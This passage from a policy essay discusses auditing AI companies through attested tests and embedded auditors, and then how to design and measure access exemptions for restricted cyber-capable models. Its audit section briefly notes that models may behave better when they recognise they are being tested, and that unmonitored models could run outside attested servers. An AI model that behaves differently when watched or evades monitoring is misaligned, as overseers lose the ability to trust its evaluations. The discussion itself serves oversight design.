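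A measurement is of little use if nobody can examine the software behind it, so Apple publishes the software within 90 days of adding it to the log. Apple also provides a research environment, described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024). Researchers can run a copy of the server software on a Mac with an Apple processor and at least 16 gigabytes of memory, send it test requests, and change or debug it. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

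This is much more open than Apple's research iPhone programme. Researchers do not have to apply, prove a track record or borrow a device, so a tinkerer or a 17-year-old can take part. They can also modify the copy freely without weakening anyone's protection, because phones will not send real requests to it.

Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers must work out how the rest function from the compiled programs. They also cannot use the simulated server to find out whether someone tampered with a chip in the data centre. Apple inspects the hardware before use and an outside observer monitors the process, but the public has to take both on trust. Apple also makes the chips and controls the root of trust.

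An AI company could publish the code of its monitoring system and attest that the code runs on every server that handles requests, without releasing the model. Outsiders could then check a claim such as "we do not store prompts from this service". Publishing the monitoring code might help attackers avoid detection, so the company could reasonably keep the detection rules secret and show them only to an auditor working inside the company.

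### Questions that need people inside the company

| Audit question | Attested test or service | Work inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Did this exact model get this score? | Yes | Yes, but the public must trust the auditor |
| Are customers using the model that passed? | Yes, if every server attests | Only while the auditor is watching |
| Did training reward deception? | No | Perhaps, with training data and checkpoints |
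| Has a model misbehaved during internal use? | Only on systems that kept attested records | Perhaps, with complete logs |
| Do staff act on warnings? | No | Perhaps, with interviews and internal messages |
| Is the company hiding another model? | No | Perhaps, with an account of all its computing |

An attested test runs only the checks written into its program. An embedded auditor who notices something strange in a transcript can ask for the training data behind it, then interview the engineer who chose that data. Following the same lead with an attested test would require a new program, which the company would have to agree to first.

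Sealing the test also does not solve the problem of models that behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. The hardware would sign the misleading score as it would any other. An auditor could include measurements of the model's internal activity in the sealed program, but only if researchers already knew which activity to look for.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A company can prove that a thousand servers run the approved monitor while it runs an unmonitored model on another server. To rule that out, an auditor needs a complete list of the company's machines, as in the data centre inspections that Baker and colleagues propose, and the right to ask employees whether the list is accurate.

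## Writing an exemption and testing whether it works

Embedded audits and attested tests do little to help an individual who needs a restricted model for their own work. That person's access depends on the wording of the rule and its exemptions.

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines for federal online services, sets out two assessments. An agency first assesses the harm an impostor could do as a member of each user group, and chooses a level of checking to match. It then assesses the harm the checks themselves would cause, including to legitimate users who fail them or give up. The agency must complete this second assessment but does not have to change anything as a result. Someone drafting an AI rule can follow the same order, and should do so before the check starts refusing people.

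### Name the capability and the attack

Writing an exemption starts with deciding which capability to restrict. "Developing working exploits with model X" is a better definition than "advanced cyber use", which leaves reviewers to guess where the limit lies. A narrow definition also restricts less ordinary work. The definition needs rewriting if reviewers disagree about the same request, or if the filter often blocks work outside it.

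Next, the drafter decides what evidence to require from applicants, asking for the least that addresses the risk. One way to do this is to list each piece of evidence beside the attack it would stop. A hardware key makes a stolen password less useful, an identity check makes it harder for a banned person to return, and a letter from a system's owner supports an applicant's claim to have permission to test it. The drafter should drop any evidence that has no attack listed beside it.

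One of OpenAI's criteria, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", would be hard to place on that list. It may help OpenAI share out limited capacity, but it is weak evidence of whether someone would misuse the model, and it probably favours people who are already well known. A requirement is also suspect if it makes many honest applicants give up while every attacker the provider later catches had passed it.

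### How often identity checks reject the right person

Many programmes ask for an ID and a selfie. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with the US General Services Administration. The 3,991 participants photographed their ID cards and faces with their own phones, once for each product. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users, the worst rejected 53.1%, and the other three rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%.

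One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. The remaining products showed no statistically clear differences between groups. However, the group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people, which made differences harder to detect.

These rates do not show how many people a real programme would permanently exclude. Participants did not learn their results, so they could not try again, and Anthropic says retaking the photo or using another ID resolves most failures. But the study also left out people who gave up partway. It tested US identity cards and did not name the vendors, so it does not show how well Persona handles a foreign passport.

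Rejecting more people does not necessarily make a check safer. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a 2025 US government test of seven systems that examine identity documents. Six missed the minimum standard for false rejections, false acceptances or both. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, while another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.8% of fakes. The best system met the minimum for false rejections and a stricter goal for false acceptances, so a provider may be able to reduce both kinds of error by switching suppliers.

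A drafter should ask the supplier for both error rates, measured on the kinds of document applicants will use. The rule should also give people who keep failing the check another way to prove their identity. NIST suggests in-person checks at places such as post offices and community centres for people without the internet access needed for a remote check. These checks could also help someone whose face or worn licence the software can't read.

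### Choose the type of exemption

The right exemption depends mainly on whom misuse would harm and what the researcher already has.

| Exemption | Section that describes it | Where it fits | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of accepted systems | How to find out who fails a check | The check examines a device | Secure, updated systems wait months for a place on the list |
| Owner's opt-out | Letting the owner turn the check off | Misuse would mainly harm the user | Other services refuse people who have used it |
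| Size threshold | Exempting small-scale and local use | Serious harm needs a lot of computing | Large users split their work into small jobs |
| Legal permission | Legal permission to test locked systems | The researcher already has the system | Researchers still lose accounts or receive legal threats |
| Vetted access or safe harbour | Admitting vetted researchers | The researcher needs a hosted model | Only large institutions get in |
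| Auditor access | Access for auditors | The question concerns the company's own conduct | The company narrows the access but keeps the broad claim |

### Who decides, and for how long

The provider's staff know what the model can do and can make routine decisions quickly, but they should not make the final decision on someone who has criticised the company. An outside reviewer can hear appeals without slowing down every application. If critics are refused more often than other applicants with similar evidence, the provider should also hand more of the first decisions to the outside reviewer.

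Applicants also need some access while they wait. When someone applies for a higher cyber tier, Anthropic gives them any lower tier they already qualify for and continues the review. Other programmes could do the same.

Approving access for 12 months, with a simple renewal, gives a project time to finish and lets unused accounts lapse. If projects often stop because a renewal is late, the term is too short or the renewal too slow. Lavinda (*After the Award*, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer AI access to academics and found that six did not state how long the access lasted. She also describes being awarded a 25-seat workspace at a university that required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting the review, she had received only an automated ticket. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it is a good reason to start the 12 months at first use.

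A refused applicant needs to know the reasons for the refusal and to have someone other than the original reviewer read the appeal. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a certificate but may not help someone whose evidence the reviewer misunderstood. If reviewers almost never reverse a decision, outsiders should re-examine a random sample of refusals.

### Applicants without a public name, a local passport or an employer

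A third-party vetter can keep a pseudonymous applicant's name from the provider, but a government may be able to compel the vetter to reveal it. If pseudonymous applicants abandon the application when they learn who will hold their ID, the provider needs to let them choose among vetters in different countries.

Foreign applicants should face the same standard as everyone else unless a specific law prevents it. The rule should name that law and explain how the provider will determine nationality, since the June order against foreign nationals shut out Americans too. A much higher refusal rate for one country needs an explanation, which may be fraud or software that cannot read that country's documents.

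People without an employer can show public bug reports, code or papers. Newcomers have none of these, so they need a supervised route. OpenAI already lets approved cybersecurity partners use its controlled models for customers, who do not get direct access. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include a defined scope, logging and human oversight. An approved nonprofit could use the models in the same way to run tests that a newcomer designs. The route is failing if supervisors accept only people they already know.

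### Records, publication and breakdowns

A provider needs some records to detect misuse, but it should keep them only as long as monitoring requires and use them for nothing else. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store these records in cloud infrastructure they control. An individual who has promised confidentiality to a source would need something similar. A retention rule is failing if researchers with approved access take their confidential work elsewhere.

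The rule could set a fixed publication date, such as 90 days after the report, which is Project Zero's usual limit. The provider could ask to delay publication of details that would let readers repeat a dangerous attack, but not disclosure that the flaw exists. Repeated extensions would suggest that the provider is using the exception to avoid criticism.

The last decision is what happens when the check itself fails. A failure can do widespread damage, as Microsoft's Windows Hardware Program shows. Developers need an account in the program to sign drivers, low-level software that Windows blocks if it is unsigned. It's FOSS's *Microsoft Locked Out VeraCrypt, WireGuard, and Windscribe from Pushing Windows Updates* reports that from October 2025 Microsoft gave developers 30 days from notification to show a government ID matching the account's main contact. VeraCrypt, which encrypts disks, and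 WireGuard and Windscribe, which protect internet connections, lost their accounts.

Microsoft had ruled out appeals for unverified accounts, according to CPO Magazine. The magazine quotes WireGuard's Jason Donenfeld asking what would happen if he urgently needed to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* includes Microsoft's reply that it had sent emails and reminders. It also reports that the company contacted two of the projects and expected to restore their access soon. Software developers may not have realised that notices about a hardware programme applied to them.

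A rule can limit this damage by letting existing users continue during a grace period, unless the provider has evidence of misuse. It should also name someone who can restore access the same day. If many users first learn of a new requirement when they lose access, the notices have failed, even if the provider sent many.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a cyber programme, and 100 of them are attackers. The check rejects 20% of the 9,900 legitimate applicants and stops 70 attackers. The provider then adds a supervised route for individuals, which admits 990 of the rejected researchers and lets through five more attackers.

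| | Check alone | Check with supervised route |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers refused | 1,980 | 990 |
| Attackers stopped | 70 | 65 |
| Researchers refused per attacker stopped | 28 | 15 |
| The same ratio if half of the stopped attackers do equal harm with open-weight models | 57 | 30 |

The ratios in the table describe the whole check, but a provider deciding on the supervised route should look only at what that route changes. It readmits 198 researchers for each extra attacker. If half of the attackers would otherwise have used open-weight models, the five extra attackers add only as much harm as two and a half, so the route readmits 396 researchers for each attacker's worth of added harm. Displacement therefore weakens the case for the check but strengthens the case for the supervised route. If half of the refused researchers also did equally well with open-weight models, the ratio for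 the check alone would return to 28.

The answer also depends on the harm an attacker could do. Let *H* be the harm from one admitted attacker, measured against the benefit of admitting one researcher. Without displacement, the total costs are:

- no check: 100*H*
- check alone: 30*H* + 1,980
- check with supervised route: 35*H* + 990

Having no check is best if *H* is below about 15, the check with the supervised route is best between 15 and 198, and the check alone is best above 198. If half of the stopped attackers turn to open-weight models, both thresholds double.

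Now suppose that one attacker could do a million times as much harm as one researcher does good, for example by making a dangerous pathogen. The supervised route would add five million units of harm for 990 units of benefit, so the provider should reject it. But the check alone still admits 30 attackers, who could do 30 million units of harm, so the provider should withhold the capability or build much stronger controls.

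A real provider does not know how many applicants are malicious. If only ten were, and the check had the same error rates, it would refuse about 285 researchers for each attacker it stopped. To measure the error rates, the provider could pay honest researchers and testers with false stories to apply. A small test would give only a rough estimate. If the check stopped 35 of 50 testers with false stories, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%.

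### A model clause

This draft covers exploit development, where misuse is serious but rarely catastrophic. A drafter would adjust the time limits to the risk.

> 1. This rule restricts only the development of working exploits with the models listed in the schedule.
> 2. The provider will admit applicants who have a record of security work and who own the systems they will test or have the owner's permission. It will not require an employer, a minimum firm size or a particular nationality unless a law named in the schedule requires it.
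> 3. Applicants may prove their identity to the provider or to an approved outside body. The outside body will confirm to the provider that a real person holds the account, but will not give the provider that person's name.
> 4. Anyone who cannot meet paragraph 2 or 3 may ask an approved organisation to run their authorised tests under supervision.
> 5. The provider will decide within ten working days and give reasons. An outside reviewer will decide late applications and appeals.
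> 6. Access lasts for 12 months from first use. The provider may suspend it immediately to prevent serious harm, but must give reasons within two working days. The user may appeal.
> 7. The provider will keep prompts only to detect misuse, for 30 days or until an open investigation ends. Users may publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it.
> 8. If the provider's check breaks down, approved users will keep their access for 30 days while the provider fixes it, unless there is evidence of misuse.
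> 9. The provider will publish the figures in the schedule every six months.

The two-person testing firm from the earlier examples is ten months old, so it fails Anthropic's small-firm route. It passes paragraph 2 if the partners can show their past work and a client's permission. But a fraudster could also pass by registering a firm and forging a client's letter, so paragraph 2 needs another sentence: "The provider may confirm permission with the system's owner." The 30-day retention in paragraph 7 could also conflict with the firm's promise of confidentiality, so the partners would have to get the client's consent to it or keep the client's data out of the model.

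The pseudonymous maintainer can use paragraph 3 if they are willing to show ID to an outside body. Their record of work is under another name, so they also need to prove that it is theirs. They could sign a message with the cryptographic key they use to sign releases of their library, and the outside body would confirm that one person holds both the ID and the key. The clause should say that the provider accepts this evidence, because a reviewer might otherwise insist that the names match.

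If the maintainer refuses to show ID to anyone, the only option left is paragraph 4, under which an approved organisation could run tests on the library and return the results. This is slower, and the supervisor would see flaws before the maintainer could fix them. But someone impersonating the maintainer would have less chance to misuse the model, because the supervisor would control every request.

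### Figures to publish

NIST recommends that organisations track how many people pass, fail or abandon an identity check, and how long complaints take to resolve. It also recommends adjusting the failure rate to account for suspected fraud. These measures are mainly for internal use, but a provider could publish similar figures about its exemption.

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Applications, including unfinished ones | Steps that make people give up |
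| Refusals by country and group | Applicants who fail unusually often |
| Median wait | Delays that amount to refusals |
| Appeals and the share upheld | Mistakes in the first decision |
| Withdrawals, with reasons | Misuse, and errors by the provider |
| Confirmed findings from exempted users | Research that the access supported |
| Approved users who have started work | Approvals that exist only on paper |

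A provider can break down refusals by group without asking every applicant about their race. NIST suggests using information the organisation already holds, such as region or age. Paid testers, like those in the General Services Administration's study, could reveal differences by skin tone. The provider should combine countries with few applicants so that nobody can identify individual applicants.

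OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish these figures for their cyber programmes. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but not how many applied, waited or failed. Reporting is also incomplete outside cybersecurity. Lavinda found that seven of the ten academic programmes reported no measure of use or results.

Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million account bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals for the first half. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period, which could mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes or that its reviewers rarely recognise them. Having outsiders check a sample of rejected appeals would help to tell which.

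The European Commission has come closest of any regulator to testing whether an exemption works. It counted applications for vetted access to platform data, but its count did not include decisions or waiting times.
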